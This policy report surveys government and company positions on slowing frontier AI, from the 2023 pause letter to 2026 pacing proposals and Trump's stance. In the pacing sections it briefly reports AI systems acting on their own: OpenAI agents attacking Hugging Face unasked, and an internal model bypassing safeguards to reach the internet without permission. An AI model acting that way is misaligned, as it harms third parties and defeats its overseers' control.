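# Government positions on slowing frontier AI

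## What would it mean for a government to slow frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time and the work of building its successors. In 2026 the leading systems are the largest models of a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. Since 2023, scientists and campaigners have asked governments to slow this work. In 2026 the heads of the companies began asking for something similar, largely because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement. They fear that this process could move too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

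"Slowing AI" is a loose phrase. A government could claim to be doing it by making a company publish its safety tests or by permanently banning a whole class of models. Comparing such measures requires knowing which models each one covers, at what stage of a model's life it applies, and how much of the decision it takes away from the company.

### Stages and thresholds

A developer makes a frontier model in stages. Pretraining comes first: the developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through the model, which learns to predict it and picks up its basic abilities along the way. It is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Later training turns the raw model into something useful, for instance by rewarding it when it finishes a programming task. Then the company's own staff put the model to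 work, often before anyone outside has seen it. Release comes last, when customers get access. (With an open-weight model, anyone can download the numbers that make it up, and after that no government can realistically call it back.)

AI self-improvement happens when companies use their models internally, a stage that is easy to overlook. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a government could only block releases, a company could still keep a dangerous model in-house and use it to build a better one.

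Governments also need a way to define which models a rule covers. So far they have usually set a training-compute threshold, so that the rule applies only to models trained with more than a given amount of computation. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one basic calculation on two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI safety, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

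Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and documented in unusual detail, shows what the numbers mean. It has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one, so a model of this size would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but outside California's frontier law. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger because two models with the same FLOP count can differ a good deal in capability. Few companies now publish the figures needed to calculate it. The proposals of late 2026 mostly use capability thresholds instead,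 which are closer to what people worry about but much harder to measure.

### The scale of restriction

Government measures fall into six steps, in order of how much they take out of a developer's hands.

1. Warnings. Officials or legislators describe the danger or urge restraint, and nobody has to do anything. On 4 September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

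2. Duties to disclose and test. The developer must look for risks and report what it finds, but the choice to go ahead stays with the developer. Business Standard gives the main examples in force or on the books: the AI Act's duties to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, and the safety frameworks that developers must publish under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

3. Conditions on release. The model may go out, but later, or to fewer people, or with some abilities held back. In the summer of 2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

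4. Halt power. The government can block the training, internal use or release of one particular model. The nearest real case is again American: Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. Export controls exist to govern what goes abroad, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to fall back on them, in remarks carried by Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

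5. A delay or cap on all frontier training. This covers every developer at the frontier, whether or not any one model has failed a test. The open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, belongs here. So does an idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a limit on how fast capability at the frontier may grow each year.

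6. Open-ended prohibition. The ban has no end date, though it may have conditions for lifting it. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, whose text reallyducksoup (2025) reproduces, would keep its ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains.)

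A moratorium is a government-ordered stop to a whole class of development. It is at step 5 if it runs for a fixed time and at step 6 if it does not. A higher step does not necessarily mean a longer delay. Compulsory tests with a long queue could delay models for months, while a power to order a halt causes no delay if officials never use it.

### What the companies and their staff asked for in 2026

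The requests grew more specific over six months. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for binding regulation modeled on aviation. He proposed that frontier models go through technical testing and that the government be able to have their release "blocked or reversed" if they fail (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). This power corresponds to step 4, but it applies only at the last stage of a model's life.

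The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures from staff at the leading companies on the first day. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. Pacing means slowing capability progress without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

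The letter's signatories requested the means to carry out step 5 on the scale at a later date, not an immediate slowdown. A government could grant the request in full without delaying any training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, saw the limited scope of the request as a strength. He argued on thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that people can support the groundwork whatever they believe about the need to intervene soon.

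People who run AI companies say they need a government's help to slow down because of competition. No single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. The companies also cannot simply agree to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identified antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, as one of the main obstacles to coordinated pauses. The paper examined four arrangements under which developers would stop when a model showed dangerous capabilities: purely voluntary pauses under public pressure, a pact among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty to test and pause.

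In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was playing a growing part in building its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). With current models, he argued, even "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

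His plan had three parts. First, companies would embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and governments should require the other frontier developers to do the same (step 2). Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would remove legal obstacles to the agreement. This aims for the same effect as step 5, but the government could need to do no more than grant an antitrust exemption. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

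On 30 November, Amodei turned to Congress, setting out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The details below draw on UA.News and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would do | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release, and report serious incidents publicly | 2 |
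| Testing and auditing | Have state agencies or licensed third parties test models, with power to block a dangerous one | 2, and 4 if a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts employee-like access | 2 |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Keep a much more capable new model out of work on its successors for 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | 5, in a mild form |
| Pacing the frontier | Block training or deployment above set capability levels unless safeguards have kept up | 4 |

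The waiting period is the hardest measure to classify. It applies to one model at a time, exempts safety work, and leaves the developer free to train and sell other things. But it would apply to every frontier developer without any finding that a model is dangerous, which is what separates step 5 from step 4. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod in a reactor. If a company produces a much better model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each new model out of capability research for between half and three quarters of that time. The previous model could still help with that research, so the loop would slow but not stop.

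For the fifth principle, Amodei considered two designs. The law could cap the computing power that all companies use to raise capabilities, or it could allow each advance past a threshold only with adequate safeguards. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds. How much this slowed AI development would depend on that agency, because a safety standard that no developer could meet would amount to a moratorium.

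Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would favour a pause that every relevant party joined. If he would, his objection is about China, and otherwise it rests on his confidence that developers can manage the risk. Mowshowitz found no argument for that confidence in Amodei's essay. He also doubted that the first two principles were strong enough, since a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but gives regulators little information.

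A few hours after Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and raising the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test would be whether humans can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a yardstick, alongside other evaluations. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki has conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

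If a state enforced these ideas, the limit relative to people would be a cap on the whole frontier (step 5), and the threshold rule would be a halt power (step 4). But Altman and Brockman describe standards shared among developers and name no state body to enforce them. They also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when it wanted an international authority, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, with the power to inspect and restrict the largest projects.

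### The companies' own pauses

Both companies also slowed their own development in 2026. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

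Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long.

No government ordered these company decisions or could have enforced them, so they don't belong on the scale of restriction. The companies can also reverse them. The decisions do give some idea of what a company gives up by slowing down. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and in The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". A company that thinks so has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals bound by the same rule.

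### The incumbency objection

Many critics focus on that interest. They allege regulatory capture, in which a market leader shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025 and said the company was using fear to get its way. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar objection to the November essay. He argued that rules written around laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents shut out newcomers, and that Amodei gave no thought to who would keep the regulator honest. The timing has not helped Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion eleven days before the essay appeared.

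The companies answer that the rules would bind only those at the frontier, which is to say themselves. OpenAI argued in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Amodei adds that compliance with a new law should not shield a company from being sued for harm, and that federal rules should set a minimum which states may exceed. (Here Anthropic had some ground to recover: in October a draft bill it was promoting leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise the part on overriding state laws.)

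This reply is fair for a small start-up, which would never reach the threshold, but weaker for a well-funded newcomer that wants to cross it. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to conceding that a slowdown for everyone would preserve the leaders' position. But if Congress copied Anthropic's version of the waiting period, only a model that advanced the frontier would trigger it, so it would mostly delay the leader.

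In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a long-standing critic of technology executives, agreed that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes and accepted that Amodei's worry might be sincere. He objected to letting the company that is winning the race set the pace for everyone. Amodei partly agrees on this point. In his November essay, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asks Congress to give the power to block a model to someone other than the companies.

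## How did governments answer the first calls for a pause, from 2023 to 2025?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 29 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called for all the main developers to join a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (step 5).

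The letter asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside experts, that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue. Its requests to policymakers included new regulators, tracking of the largest pools of computing power, an auditing system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Over the next two years, governments took up much of this list but not the moratorium.

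Governments would have had trouble turning the Future of Life Institute's open letter into a rule. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so a government would have had to set the threshold itself. The letter did get plenty of attention. Early signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Elon Musk also signed, and the number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

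### The first replies

A reporter raised the letter at the White House the next day and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), also records laughter when the reporter quoted a researcher's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die".

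The following week, President Biden told his science advisers that AI could help with disease and climate change, but that the country also had to address the risks to society, the economy and national security (VentureBeat, *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI*). On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies (Boak, 2023, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*). In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test models for security risks before release.

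Paul Scully (2023), a UK technology minister, replied in a written answer of 17 April titled *Artificial Intelligence*. He first cast doubt on the letter, saying that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine, that some researchers whose work it cited had apparently raised concerns, and that it was not expressly aimed at the UK or any other government. He then argued that British policy already matched the institute's calls to action, because a white paper published on the same day as the letter promised a central team to monitor AI risks. That was a fair claim about the letter's list for policymakers, but he gave no view on the pause itself.

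The government was also asked whether Britain would seek a six-month pause through the United Nations Security Council. In its answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it endorsed "a collaborative approach" with international partners and did not mention a pause. Britain took AI to the Security Council that July, for the council's first debate on the subject, but did not propose a halt there.

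The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when twelve legislators working on it, ranging from Greens to conservatives, published a letter of their own (European Parliament, 2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* dates the letter to the same day, 17 April. The legislators shared some of the institute's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They said they agreed with its core message, which they took to be that AI needed "significant political attention", although the institute's letter had asked for a pause.

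The EU legislators promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products are built on, and these rules became the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. They also asked President Biden and the European Commission's president to convene a world summit on AI, and invited other countries, including non-democratic ones, to "exercise restraint and responsibility".

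### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March, one day after the letter appeared, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, and OpenAI took the service offline there. The timing made the order look like a reply to the letter.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had opened an urgent investigation after a leak of users' data and conversations. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its algorithms. The Garante also found that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people and that nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. It issued the order under Article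 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data.

The conditions for lifting the block were also about privacy. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures and required seven of them by the end of April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object and correct errors, change the legal basis for training on users' data, and ask users their age. The other two measures were a plan for proper age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the nine limited how capable a model could be. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI made enough changes to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April.

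For those four weeks, the order worked much like halt power (step 4) over one product in one country. It was far from a moratorium, because OpenAI could still serve every other market and train a successor, and the order did not apply to other developers. Data protection law can apply to training, as the complaint about legal basis shows, but it governs whose data a company uses and on what grounds. It does not limit how powerful a model a company can train with lawful data.

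The block was not government policy either. The Garante is independent, and Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called its decision disproportionate, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) overturned the fine. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a single base in the EU answers to the regulator of that country, and in February 2024 the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The court held that the Garante should have handed the pending case to Ireland, even though it concerned earlier conduct. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the penalty as Europe's only fine on generative AI under the GDPR. A national regulator that tried to halt a frontier model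 on privacy grounds would probably face the same jurisdictional problem.

### London, Washington and Bletchley, autumn 2023

No leading laboratory had paused by the time the six months ended in late September, but politicians had become more willing to discuss catastrophe. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

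Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, cited that statement in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely, though nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He also said that companies should not be left to assess their own work. Even so, Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because his government would always presume in favour of innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. It would first build expertise in a new AI Safety Institute, which would test models.

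Sunak's second reason was that the systems were not yet well understood. The pause letter started from the same premise, but it called for developers to wait until someone understood the systems, whereas Sunak wanted legislators to wait. His position makes sense if the dangerous models are still some way off and the institute learns faster than the companies build, but he offered no test for telling when either condition had stopped holding.

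The UK government repeated in February 2024 that it was determined "not to rush to regulate AI", as quoted in Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*. In the government's own *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the responsible minister called the policy "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". The government now also argued that relying on existing regulators would keep Britain more agile than its competitors, Computer Weekly reported. Because this argument is about economic competition, a better understanding of AI would not settle it.

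The United States went further, to step 2. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, four days after Sunak's speech. It required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

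The order's threshold was well above the letter's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a developer could use nearly five times as much computation before having to report a training run. Officials would have heard about a large run in advance, but the order gave them no power to stop it.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Donald Trump took office. He revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) shows. Three days later he told his advisers to identify anything done under it that might obstruct his AI policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Four weeks after the repeal,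 xAI released Grok 3, which by Epoch AI's estimates was probably the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Two days after Biden signed his order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accepted that frontier models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. They also accepted that substantial risks could come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want and that people cannot correct.

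This was a notable concession, because the United States and China had now signed a cautious version of an idea that had drawn laughter in the White House briefing room seven months earlier. In practice, the declaration stayed at step 1. It did not limit training, set a threshold at which developers should stop, or create a body to inspect them. The signatories described the pace of change as "rapid and uncertain" and concluded that they urgently needed to understand the risks better. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and left each country to make its own policy. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release, though this depended on the companies' cooperation.

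### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

At the next summit, in Seoul, companies made the most demanding promise of the period. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Each promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk was intolerable, test its models against that level, and publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below it. If a company could not keep the risk below that level, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

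Taken literally, this is a conditional pause. It covers development as well as deployment, so a company that honours it has to stop training a model that it cannot make safe. But the company itself sets the threshold, picks the tests, interprets the results and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the text, home governments should have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but there is no penalty for breaking the promise, and a company can change its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

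The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments as an achievement of the summit, but neither made them law. The promise therefore resembles step 4 in content, though the governments themselves took only step 1. An optimist could argue that voluntary frameworks help legislators, because it is easier to make companies follow a procedure they have already written down, as California later did with SB 53. Publication was patchy at first. Twenty companies had signed up, but by March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with a published framework.

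At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France. Official thresholds would have let outsiders judge whether a company's own thresholds were reasonable. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

### The turn in Paris, February 2025

The summit in France produced no shared thresholds. The hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to jobs, culture, energy use and access for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. About sixty countries, including China, signed a final statement in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It mentioned safety but had nothing comparable to the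 Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm.

J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, went much further than the hosts. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules on privacy and online content for burdening American companies. He also raised a version of the objection that safety rules favour incumbents, telling governments to be wary when a large established company asks for them.

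The United States then declined to sign the final statement and gave little explanation beyond the speech. Britain also declined, but for almost the opposite reason to Vance's complaint of too much governance. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the American lead. Its stated objection was consistent with the line it had taken at Bletchley, but refusing to sign did nothing to strengthen the statement, and many observers assumed that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with Washington.

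Paris was a retreat within step 1 of the scale. The shared emphasis on danger disappeared, and so did the prospect that the work on thresholds would lead to anything binding. No government gave up a power to restrict AI there, since none of the earlier summits had created one. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

With the summits no longer heading towards restrictions, campaigners asked for something stronger. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

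The 2023 pause would have ended after six months unless someone extended it. The new ban would continue by default, and those who wanted to build superintelligence would have to make the case for lifting it. That moved the request from step 5 to step 6. It also targeted a much narrower thing, a kind of AI that did not yet exist, so ordinary model development could in principle continue. In practice a regulator would need some way of telling in advance which training run might go too far, and the statement does not supply one. Nor does it explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how anyone would measure the public's consent. (A poll that the institute released around the same time found that 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe, or never built.)

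The signatories were a more varied group than in 2023. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, joined them. The Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed. Most of the best-known signatories from politics and the military had left office, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chief executives of the leading AI companies did not sign. By August 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

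No government is known to have endorsed the statement, and neither the White House nor the Chinese leadership publicly took up its two conditions. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House until that August, dismissed it as too vague to turn into policy.

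## Why does the Trump administration refuse to slow AI development?

The Trump administration had settled its policy well before the heads of the AI companies asked for a slowdown. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump told his agencies to draw up a plan for keeping America dominant in AI, and in July they produced *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In its opening statement, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

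America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and it calls for research into understanding and controlling such systems. It also asks the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it gives the center no power to delay or block a model's release.

Trump also tried to stop states from regulating AI in the absence of federal rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. The White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which has no legal force of its own. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar,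 2026), Trump signed an order in June 2026 that left companies to decide whether the government should review their new models.

### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Amodei published his first pacing essay on Saturday 12 September. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at Doonbeg, his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he conceded "we can put guardrails" on AI, but said "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he also said he would not downplay people's concerns and that AI would bring "more good than bad".

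Trump was harsher on Monday, when he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, Trump told the audience over the speakerphone that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Vice-President Vance was milder, saying that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that frontier companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had voiced much the same suspicion in Paris.

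Within weeks Trump's tone softened. After a dinner with Amodei, he told *Time* magazine on 28 September that their views were only "a little bit different". Then the Democrats won the midterm elections decisively. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* noted that he did not make clear what level of safeguards he would accept. When interviewer Ross Douthat asked whether he thought the risk was not real, Trump said it was "not nearly as real" as others made out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026).

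Eleven days later he addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, China. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes the speech at length. Trump called AI "super intelligence" or "SI", described it as "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution" and said that Americans had invented it. He said "We have to be careful. We have to cherish it," since it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States would not allow it.

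News reports emphasized different parts of Trump's speech at the APEC summit in China. *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, a Yonhap report in Korea JoongAng Daily, opened with his call for caution, while Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) led with his refusal to accept regulation. "Globalist regulation" suggests rules made by international bodies, but "anything to control" AI would also include an American law. He did not oppose every kind of international agreement, since four days earlier the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains.

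Trump's position changed less over these two months than the quotations suggest. He had already conceded at Doonbeg that guardrails were possible, and in November he still made them conditional on staying ahead of China. But he did stop calling the danger a hoax, at least in the reported remarks, and began to describe it as something he could manage.

### Testing the argument

Trump has never set out his case in one place. Put together, his statements rest on four premises:

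1. The United States leads in AI, and the leader gains a decisive advantage.
2. China would not slow down if America did.
3. The government can deal with misconduct using the powers it already has.
4. The catastrophes that people fear will not happen.

If all four claims are true, slowing AI development would sacrifice something valuable for no benefit. If catastrophe is possible, the case against slowing down depends on the race with China and on how good the existing powers are.

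Few people dispute the American lead. Trump said in November that China was "one year behind us", and Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker reported. But a lead also gives America some time to slow down. If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. The "extra year or two" of alignment work that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it. The size of the lead is therefore a reason for America not to slow down alone for long, but hardly a reason to avoid a short slowdown.

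"Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the winner stays in control of what it builds, which the companies now doubt. Some people who share that doubt still value the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually favours caution, wrote in *AI #197* on thezvi that unexpected new capabilities could be terrifying, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

Trump's evidence that China would not slow is mostly his impression of Xi Jinping, whom he described to Douthat as "all-in" on SI. He also said China "has no guardrails", which is legally wrong because China has binding rules on AI services. In September, he had instead said on Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" and "you can do anything in China", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. If that is true, Xi could slow Chinese AI by deciding to, which makes an agreement with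 him more attractive.

Trump may well be right about China, but he is guessing, because nobody has publicly tested a joint slowdown. At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI. Trump had flown home before the leaders met, and his government had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Xi talked about cooperation and shared benefits but did not offer to slow down, and in 2026 the *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan.

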